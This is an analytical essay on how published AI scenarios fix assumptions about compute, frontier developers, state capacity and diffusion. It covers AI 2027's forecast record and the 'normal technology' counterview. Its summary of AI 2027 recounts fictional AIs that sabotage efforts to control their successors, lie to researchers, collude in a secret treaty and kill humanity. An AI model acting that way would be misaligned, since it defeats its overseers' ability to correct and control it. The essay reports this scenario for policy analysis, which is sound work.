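# What published AI scenarios hold fixed, and what follows for governance if they are wrong

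## What AI scenarios are and how they fix assumptions

An AI scenario is a detailed account of one possible future in which artificial intelligence becomes much more capable or much more widely used. Governments, companies, think tanks and independent researchers write these accounts, often as year-by-year stories, to help people decide in advance what to do. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) defines a scenario as an account of a possible future situation that grows out of present-day events, trends and policies. Readers can therefore check its starting point and dispute the steps that follow.

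Scenario planning is much older than its use for AI. The French government, the RAND Corporation (an American policy research institute) and the US military adopted it in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). Well-known AI examples include AI 2027, a story of a fast race between a few developers, and the UK government's AI Scenarios 2030, a set of five contrasting futures.

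Scenario writers vary some factors from one story to the next and hold others fixed, treating them as given throughout. Four fixed assumptions recur. The first is that computing power, or compute, keeps growing, so that developers train and run each generation of models on far more of it than the last. The second is that a few frontier developers, the organisations whose best models are at or close to the most capable in the world, stay ahead of everyone else. The third is that governments have the state capacity the story needs, meaning that they can learn what is happening, make a decision, enforce it and keep it in force. The fourth is that diffusion, the spread of AI into use by firms, governments and the public, happens at a particular speed. Much advice on governing AI depends on at least one of these assumptions.

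### Forecasts, stress tests and plans

Barnett and colleagues use a common division of scenarios into predictive (what will happen?), explorative (what can happen?) and normative (how can we reach a given target?). There are AI scenarios of all three types.

*AI 2027* is a forecast by a research group called the AI Futures Project. It describes what the group thought likely, so events can prove it wrong. The UK Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* for stress-testing policies. It wants officials to ask how a policy would fare in each of the five futures, and it expects the real future to mix elements of them all. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, similarly offers its economic scenarios to 2030 as a way to compare the consequences of different assumptions, and attaches no probabilities to them.

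Some scenarios present a plan as a story. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Its authors call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do predict what would follow if it were adopted. Readers therefore have to judge the advice and the forecast separately.

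The effect of a wrong assumption depends on how a scenario is used. In a forecast, it makes the prediction unreliable. In a stress test, it leaves a policy untested against the conditions that later occur, even if every scenario in the set is internally consistent. In a plan, it leads a government to follow advice whose preconditions are not met. A scenario's assumptions therefore matter even when it is not meant as a prediction.

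### Why something has to stay fixed

The simplest reason scenarios fix assumptions is that there are too many possible combinations to explore. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios with several endings in *The future of AI*. According to its account of the method, CFG began with 25 factors that could alter a major decision about AI. Even with only two values each, yes or no, 25 factors would give more than 33 million combinations. CFG kept nine factors, which still allows 512 combinations, and cut those down to about ten stories.

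CFG excluded some futures on logical grounds. It dropped those in which Washington and Beijing race for AI supremacy although AI has not begun to automate AI research, reasoning that without that prospect neither government would treat AI as a security emergency. It excluded others for convenience, including futures with powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but no large-scale misuse. CFG granted that such futures are not unlikely, but misuse seemed more relevant to policymakers, and the team wanted a manageable number of scenarios. An official who uses a set built this way to test a restriction on open-weight models will see the misuse it prevents but few of its downsides.

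The more detailed scenarios are, the fewer planners can write and the more each one has to take for granted. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls an early trial at Shell's French company, where planners combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, into four scenarios. Describing each one as fully as a normal company plan would have almost quadrupled their work.

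### Predetermined elements and critical uncertainties

Pierre Wack, who ran the Shell division responsible for scenarios from 1971 to 1981, held that planners should fix what is already settled. He called these things predetermined elements, meaning events that have happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Scenarios should vary the critical uncertainties, which are the important matters that remain unsettled.

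The distinction proved useful at Shell. For each oil exporter, Wack's team compared the country's reserves with its ability to spend more oil income usefully. They concluded that no country had plenty of both, so the states with the most oil had the least reason to pump it as fast as their customers wanted. By 1973 the planners regarded a sharp rise in prices as predetermined, but left open its timing, its size and how everyone would react.

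In an earlier set of four scenarios, Shell's planners varied economic growth, oil demand and the role of coal and nuclear power. Yet in all four, the producer governments raised their take in 1975, when an existing price agreement came up for renegotiation. The main scenarios of 1972 also put the supply disruption in 1975, but the shock came in the autumn of 1973. The planners had the direction right but the timing two years late. Comparing the four scenarios could not have revealed the error, because all four shared it.

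The distinction between events that have already happened and those that are only forecast also applies to AI, with some care. Chips on order and power stations under construction resemble the former, while a growth rate that an author extends for ten years is closer to a forecast.

### Which assumptions carry the weight

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to write doctrine for up to 30 years ahead. Wack's method starts from the world, whereas theirs starts from an existing plan and is designed to find its weak points. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) counts an assumption as important only if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. The Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent heavily on preparing to do so,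 but this assumption did not count as important because the Army's concept of operations would have stayed the same without allies. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective did count, because the concept would have been in serious trouble if they were not.

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, Dewar renames such assumptions "load-bearing". He calls an assumption "vulnerable" if future events could plausibly overturn it, and tells planners to concentrate on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. He illustrates three ways to deal with them using the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. A signpost is a warning that an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain. A shaping action, such as booking the table, makes the assumption more likely to hold. A hedging action, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in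 case the host's own breaks down, prepares for the assumption's failure.

The most dangerous assumptions are often the ones nobody wrote down. Dewar and colleagues found 15 explicit and eight implicit assumptions behind the Army's concept, and among the examples they list, only the implicit ones were arguably important. Dewar also describes a manufacturing company whose plans, in late 2000, assumed the boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback to hear this called an assumption, and the market turned before the company had properly considered a downturn. Both cases come from the method's developers, and Dewar admits that the surprises a method has prevented are hard to count, but the cases show that people can rely on an assumption without noticing it.

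### Four grades of openness

Dewar and colleagues divide implicit assumptions into those that planners have not recognised and those they have suppressed. Readers of a published scenario can rarely tell the two apart, so it is more useful to ask where an assumption appears.

The most open way to treat an assumption is to vary it. GO-Science combined six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce its five futures, so readers can see what happens when each uncertainty takes a different value.

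An author may instead hold the assumption fixed and state it in the main text. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) do this in the introduction to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report on when AI might match people at most economically valuable work. They largely assume that investment, scaling and improvement will continue, list ways this assumption could fail, and say they do not develop a stagnation scenario in detail.

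An author may also state an assumption less openly, only in a supplement or a footnote. CFG explains in an appendix that the compute used for the largest training run grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in its slowest scenario and 3.5 in its fastest, with the rates falling over time. The stories depend on these rates, but a minister who reads only the stories will not see them.

An assumption is silent when neither the main text nor the supplements state it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accuses AI 2027 of having one. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers in the story while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they were. The charge that an assumption is silent always comes from a critic, and it is hard to prove because it takes a search of everything the authors published.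 Others can also dispute it. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and he and Eli Lifland, who both co-wrote AI 2027, joined a long discussion of it there.

Scenarios outside AI also often disclose their assumptions poorly. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of the climate scenarios of 24 large Australian companies, most of which gave little detail on their assumptions. But an author can clearly state an assumption that a scenario depends on and still be wrong about it.

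### A test for the reader

Readers can use the RAND definition of importance to test an assumption in any scenario. They state the assumption as a sentence that could be false, reverse it while leaving everything else in place, and follow the story forward from the point where the change first matters. They then check whether the outcome differs and whether the advice does.

In AI 2040, for example, the countries in the deal pause development until they are confident that they have dealt with the risk of weight theft (the stealing of a model's trained parameters), and they resume in January 2030. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of further research from one of the scenario's authors, says that the plan does not depend on this date, because countries that lacked confidence could simply stay paused. He regards it as "somewhat loadbearing" that the countries can eventually agree on whether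 such theft is possible. The plan would run late if the date slipped, but without that agreement the countries would have no shared basis on which to resume.

The two questions at the end of the test can have different answers. If compute stopped growing, a story about runaway AI might end quite differently, but repairing the software that hospitals depend on would still be sound advice. A recommendation is robust if it stays worth following when an assumption fails, and contingent if it is worth following only when the assumption holds. A contingent recommendation may still be excellent advice while its assumption holds.

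Because factors change together, reversing one assumption and leaving everything else in place can produce a world that makes no sense, like the arms races that CFG rejected. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to build a fictitious but plausible world around the failed assumption and explore that. It also helps to reverse an assumption in both directions. Compute, for example, could grow faster or slower than an author expects, and the two errors may invalidate different advice.

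### Scenario scrutiny and its main weakness

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027 and AI 2040, argues for writing long, detailed stories. It claims that many policy proposals for advanced AI fail once somebody tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The method is to keep asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. For example, an international pause looks simpler in the abstract than when the writer has to explain why no signatory cheats.

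Their best evidence comes from a mistake they made while drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause. They noticed that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist, so they added a crash programme to build it. This also changed their actual policy priorities. Larsen argues that rival plans are more likely to contain hidden contradictions because they are more abstract. He says nobody has publicly worked through any of them as a story in nearly as much depth.

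Another of their examples shows how much a policy's apparent success depends on the scenario's assumptions. They imagine that Congress has made AI developers strictly liable for harm, and apply this law to the world of AI 2027, where a company must either press on with an AI it does not trust or lose its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. Liability hardly matters there. But they concede that it might matter a good deal to someone whose main worry is malicious use, in a world where courts still have time to make companies pay. The exercise tests a policy and a set of assumptions together, so if the policy fails, either may be at fault. They also don't treat success in a scenario as enough to justify a policy. They compare a good scenario to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client should require but which does not by itself win the contract.

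The more serious objection, from psychology, is that people often judge a story more likely when events are added to it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Each added event lowers the story's probability or leaves it the same, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the last term is at most 1. Ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance given the ones before, have only about a 35 per cent chance of all happening.

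Professionals also make the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The
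second estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion is only one of the ways in which relations could break down. Tversky and Kahneman explain that a vivid cause leads people to judge how likely the effect would be given that cause, and to overlook how likely the cause itself is.

They add that someone who judges a plan by its story will tend to overrate its chance of success. A plan succeeds through a sequence of steps, each of which can look likely, but it can fail in many separate ways, each of which looks unlikely.

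The experiment used scenarios one sentence long, so it cannot show how far a long AI narrative sways its readers. The AI Futures Project nonetheless warns that people rate easily imagined events as more probable, that a story does not show which details its conclusions depend on, and that anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of writing one. Brookings (2020) likewise found anchoring more likely when planners rely on a single scenario. Tversky and Kahneman allow that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. This is consistent with the warnings, because detail helps reveal whether a plan contradicts itself but is a poor guide to how likely the scenario is. The AI Futures Project's remedy is to write many scenarios from different starting points, and Larsen invites others to vary anything on AI 2040's list of assumptions.

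### The recommendations at stake

Nine kinds of recommendation recur in the debate over AI scenarios, and each may depend on one or more of the four assumptions.

- Compute thresholds place extra duties on any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute.
- Export controls stop or limit the sale of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to certain countries.
- Approval before release obliges a developer to get a regulator's permission before it offers a new model to the public.
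- Outside testing lets evaluators who do not work for the developer examine a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour.
- Agreements between developers commit rival companies to common rules, such as a pause when a model shows a specified danger.
- International treaties bind states to shared limits; CFG's version needs at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China.
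- A national project makes a government the owner, director or major funder of frontier AI development.
- Resilience measures reduce the harm that AI can do regardless of who built it, for instance through better software security or faster detection of outbreaks.
- Labour-market policy supports workers whose jobs AI changes or removes, through retraining, income support or tax.

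## The case for a fast race between a few developers

Some forecasters expect advanced AI to arrive through a short race between a handful of developers. They argue that AI will soon be able to do AI research, so each generation of models will help build the next. The first company to reach that point could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one before most firms, voters and officials notice. If this is right, governments have little time to act, and the most important events will happen inside a few companies.

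### Situational Awareness

The best-known early statement of this view is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He extrapolated from two trends: developers had been roughly tripling the compute behind their largest models each year, and better algorithms had been adding a similar gain. Together, he estimated, these trends increased effective compute, which counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as if they were extra hardware, about tenfold a year. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use a computer and stay on one task for a long time. He thought that another step as large as the one from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 could plausibly produce models able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

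Beyond that point Aschenbrenner relied less on the trends. He thought huge numbers of copies of such a model, all working on AI research, could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He expected the US government to step in by 2027 or 2028 and lead a national project, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence or keep it from Chinese spies. His forecast therefore depended on the government seeing what was coming and organising a vast secret programme within a few years.

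### AI 2027 step by step

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar argument as a month-by-month story. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the companies and governments involved. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had some standing as a forecaster. In a scenario from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

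In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. It concentrates on models that speed up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without AI. Agent-2, in January 2027, triples the pace. OpenBrain keeps this model for internal deployment, meaning use in its own work, and only a small circle of staff and officials, along with some Chinese spies, know what it can do.

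China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research. Companies pool their ideas, data and chips, and the state builds a giant data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station, which soon receives over 80 per cent of the country's new AI chips. China still can't catch up, so in February 2027 its agents steal Agent-2's weights. According to an appendix, they use an insider's credentials to copy 4 per cent of the file from each of 25 servers, in less than two hours altogether. The US President considers nationalising OpenBrain, but his advisers persuade him to wait.

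OpenBrain then automates its research. In March 2027 it has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human and is cheap enough for the company to run 200,000 copies. By September it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and the Chinese project is only two months behind.

OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones they intended, and that it is sabotaging their attempts to control its successors. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to keep using the model. The story has two endings, one for each decision, and in both the committee votes six to four.

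In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of the company, and by the end of 2027 Agent-5 has become a trusted adviser to much of the government. American and Chinese AIs run an arms race in 2028 and then arrange a peace treaty that secretly serves their own interests. In 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

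In the slowdown ending, which Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend, the committee restricts Agent-4, and OpenBrain shuts it down after an enlarged research team catches it lying. The company returns to models that reason in readable English and loses its lead as a result. To restore the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the next five American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, raising its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. It eventually builds a superintelligence that does what its makers want. Most people live well, but a committee of ten to 20 executives and officials controls the AI.

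AI 2027 has two endings that start from roughly the same premises. Comparing them shows how much might depend on one vote in October 2027, but it cannot test the premises they share, such as fast growth in compute and a small number of close rivals. Comparing Shell's four scenarios has the same limitation.

### What the authors take as given

The fullest argument is for the growth of compute. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of five supplements to the story, projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and reach ten times its early 2025 size by December 2027. Dean gets the annual rate by multiplying two trends: chips become about 1.35 times as efficient each year, and factories produce about 1.65 times as many of them, with advanced packaging and fast memory as the main limits on output. He also expects the leading company's share of the total to grow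 by about half each year, so its compute grows by a factor of 3.4 a year.

Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow the growth in chip production after 2027, from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25. He calls his projections of chip production and ownership informed but uncertain, and his account of how the leader would use its chips a best guess.

AI 2027 gives much less support for the size of the lead. The main text puts the gap at three to nine months, in brackets, without deriving it. The story suggests that the gap persists because OpenBrain's models speed up its research more than its rivals' models speed up theirs. Dean adds that the largest two or three developers could each have 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. A footnote argues briefly that the Chinese gap was wider than release dates suggest. DeepSeek released its R1 model only a month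 after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months.

Theft narrows the lead in the story, and another supplement defends that step. AI Futures Project's *Research*, a page summarising the supplements, predicts that poor security will let thieves take AI models and that espionage will expose valuable algorithmic secrets. The story gives less attention to open-weight models. One matches OpenBrain's older Agent-0 in early 2026, but such models play almost no part after that. This matters because a committee in Washington can control the pace of AI only while very few organisations are close to the frontier. If ten organisations were level with OpenBrain, the vote on Agent-4 would have much less effect.

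Until October 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, the US government watches OpenBrain and helps to protect it but does little to restrain it. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts cannot stop the company because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project calls major government intervention unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer. The timelines supplement, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, turns this expectation into a formal condition by assuming no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves, no large catastrophe and no significant disruption to supply chains.

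The same governments, however, do difficult things quickly when the race requires it. China brings its best researchers into one project within about a year. In the slowdown ending, Washington absorbs five rival companies within weeks. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that this works because the companies' leaders cooperate, and concedes elsewhere that resistance would make it "a huge political and legal nightmare". Its governments are better at competing than at holding a company back. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to take charge, whereas in AI 2027 it mostly reacts to a company that is already ahead.

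Adoption speeds up partway through *AI 2027*. In 2026, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's models. By October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only 1 per cent over the past year. Once superintelligence arrives, the physical economy changes extremely fast. In the race ending, factories produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. *AI 2027* acknowledges in a footnote that its factories switch to making robots faster than any real conversion in history, but argues that superintelligent managers would direct every step.

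All four assumptions are stated somewhere, but someone who read only the main story would miss the formal condition that nobody slows AI down and most of the reasons for the compute figures.

### Why slow adoption barely matters

Many sceptics expect AI to change the world slowly because firms, regulators and factories are slow. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post by co-author Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, separates this objection into two bottlenecks. Limits on inputs such as compute slow the improvement of AI, and building times and regulations slow its effect on the economy. If both hold, AI has to automate part of the economy, including chip factories, then use the additional chips to become more capable, in a cycle that takes decades.

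AI 2027 disputes the first bottleneck. Better researchers can get more out of the same chips, and Alexander notes that algorithmic progress accounts for about half of AI scaling since 2020. The cycle can therefore stay inside one company, without any hospital, bank or ministry adopting AI. The company's models propose and run experiments that yield better algorithms, which it uses to train better models. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, focus on software because a developer can apply a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture at scale.

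Their supplement covers takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. They first estimate how long humans alone, with a fixed supply of chips, would need to get from one milestone to the next. Then they estimate how much AI would speed up the work at each milestone, and run a simulation in which the speed-up rises gradually between milestones.

| Milestone | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed-up from AI | Median forecast | Date in race ending |
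|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years | 5 times | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 times | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | – | 2,000 times | April 2028 | December 2027 |

For the first gap, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, they expect humans to need about four years to get from one to the other. Working five times as fast would cut that to just under ten months, and working 25 times as fast would cut it to about two months. Because the speed-up rises from five times to 25 times along the way, the simulation's median is roughly four months.

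The calculation does allow for bottlenecks inside the company. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but expect research as a whole to go only five times faster, because someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. The calculation also allows for diminishing returns, since each improvement is harder to find than the last.

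The weakest part is the estimate of how long humans would take without AI. For the last gap, the median is 95 years, but the 80 per cent interval runs from 2.4 years to a million. A one-year takeoff is therefore the middle of an extremely wide range. Even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Since December 2025 the forecast has carried a warning that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

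Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that training compute stops growing once the superhuman coder exists, so a chip shortage that began in mid-2027 might come too late to prevent the takeoff. A shortage in 2025 or 2026 would delay the superhuman coder. The leading company would still need its existing chips for experiments. Dean expects the share of its compute used for research experiments to rise from 4 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent at the end of 2027, while the share used to serve customers falls from 33 to 13 per cent.

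Customers still matter because they help pay for the chips. Dean projects that the leading company's revenue will rise from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, and that it will spend about $100 billion on compute that year. If buyers held back before then, the company might not be able to afford the hardware it needs to automate research. The race view can therefore hold even if most of the economy changes slowly, as long as enough customers pay for AI early on.

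Slow robot factories would constrain the AI, but perhaps too late to help. In the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control, and the robot factories come after that. If robots took ten years to build instead of two, the AI would have to wait longer before acting openly, but it would already be advising the people who could stop it.

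Rules written for products also don't cover a feedback loop inside a company. In the story, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-3. OpenBrain uses the full model internally for four months before releasing a smaller version to the public in July 2027, and outside evaluators receive that smaller version a week before its release. A law requiring approval before release would have the same gap unless it also covered internal deployment.

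A compute threshold could bring OpenBrain under regulation early, but it would be a poor guide to when the danger had sharply increased. In Dean's projection, Agent-2 takes about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, and Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add about half that amount. Total training compute therefore only doubles between Agent-2, which helps researchers, and Agent-4, which outperforms all of them.

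### How the forecast has fared

In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one for these events. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the events more likely than not to have happened, were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested at publication that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team considered possible.

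For a while the group's forecasts moved later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, then compared the scenario with events. They estimated the pace of progress on each measurable prediction, where 100 per cent means on schedule and 50 per cent means half as fast. Overall, progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75 per cent in July 2026 after more data came in, and in August the group put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

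The predictions behind the average varied in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best model would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Compute was growing mostly on schedule, although Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. AI's contribution to software research was behind schedule, mainly because the two had lowered their estimate of its starting point.

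If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Even on this slower schedule, a government would have only a few years to prepare.

The forecasts then began to move earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that progress in coding agents had been faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work.

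By August the group was using coding speed-ups as its preferred guide, but the evidence on them varied widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of four times in an internal survey, though Lifland and his co-authors suspect that employees overestimate. Kokotajlo settled on a factor of two.

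The largest shift came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from these figures, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to reach that figure is to take 80 per cent of one doubling, which is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 story.

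This is compatible with the February grading because the two results measure different things. The grading compared many measures, including test scores, revenue and compute, with where the story said they would be by the end of 2025. The November estimate concerns how quickly research was advancing at one company almost a year later, and how much of that speed came from AI. Progress can be behind schedule at one point and still be faster than planned soon afterwards. There was also a real change between the two dates, because AI's contribution to research was one of the measures behind schedule in February.

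The November figure of 1.7 is also more impressive than it looks beside the story's larger multipliers. In March 2027 of the story, Agent-3 makes algorithmic progress four times as fast. About half of all progress had come from better algorithms and half from more compute, so in the story this only doubles overall progress. The 1.7 also refers to overall progress, so it is fairer to compare it with that doubling.

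Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November was under 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive at some point in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

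The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate of the acceleration at a single company, which Lifland and colleagues call their most important source. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, much of the reason for the change disappears. Among the other methods they tried, extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. These results make the forecast less dependent on one model, although several of the methods draw on evidence from the same company.

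Like the original timelines supplement, the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Its authors want governments and companies to bring one about, through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement of the kind they describe in AI 2040. If governments acted on this advice and a superhuman researcher failed to arrive in 2027 as a result, the forecast would not have been wrong. An official who quotes the date without the condition presents it as a fact about the technology, when it also depends on the government not acting.

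## The case for slow spread through ordinary institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think most of the important decisions rest with the hospitals, factories, courts and ministries that choose whether and how to use the technology, rather than with the AI companies. If they are right, governments have time to adapt, and emergency powers over a few developers could do more harm than good.

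Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Knight First Amendment Institute published two weeks after AI 2027 appeared. By "normal" they do not mean trivial, since they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe what they regard as the median outcome, but they give no probabilities and decline to write a year-by-year story. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they recall that when the AI 2027 team asked them what 2027 would look like, they replied that it would look much like 2025. Their essay still describes a possible future in some detail, so readers can test its assumptions as they would a scenario's.

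### Why each stage takes its own time

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often lump together as AI progress. Methods are general techniques, such as large language models. Applications are the products that companies build with those methods. Adoption happens when people and organisations change what they do in order to use the products. Each has its own speed limits, so a breakthrough in methods does not remove the limits on the other two.

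Games and driving show how far applications can lag behind methods. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, and data from those drives improved the software further. That loop took more than two decades because a crash does far more harm than a lost game, so developers could expand testing only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is difficult. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry, or even in each firm.

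Test scores can hide this gap. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of American bar exam takers, but the exam mainly tests knowledge of the law. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement and has no single correct answer, which makes it more valuable to automate and harder to score. In February 2026 the two men and several co-authors proposed measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability was lagging, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

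Adoption is slowest where errors can hurt people. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to help decide how to treat them, such as criminal risk scores. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. The record of a more complex tool helps explain the caution. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

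Organisations change slowly even when safety is not a concern. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. They would have needed to make these changes even with better generators.

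The argument's main strength is that it does not require AI progress to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor told readers disappointed by GPT-5 in 2025 not to count that as support for the argument, and said that a breakthrough the next day should not count against it either. So test scores can neither confirm nor refute it. The evidence has to come from how people use AI, which the two camps also disagree about.

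The historical comparison also has a weakness, because AI might do some of the work of its own adoption, while electricity could not help a factory owner plan a new factory. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

### How people are supposed to keep control

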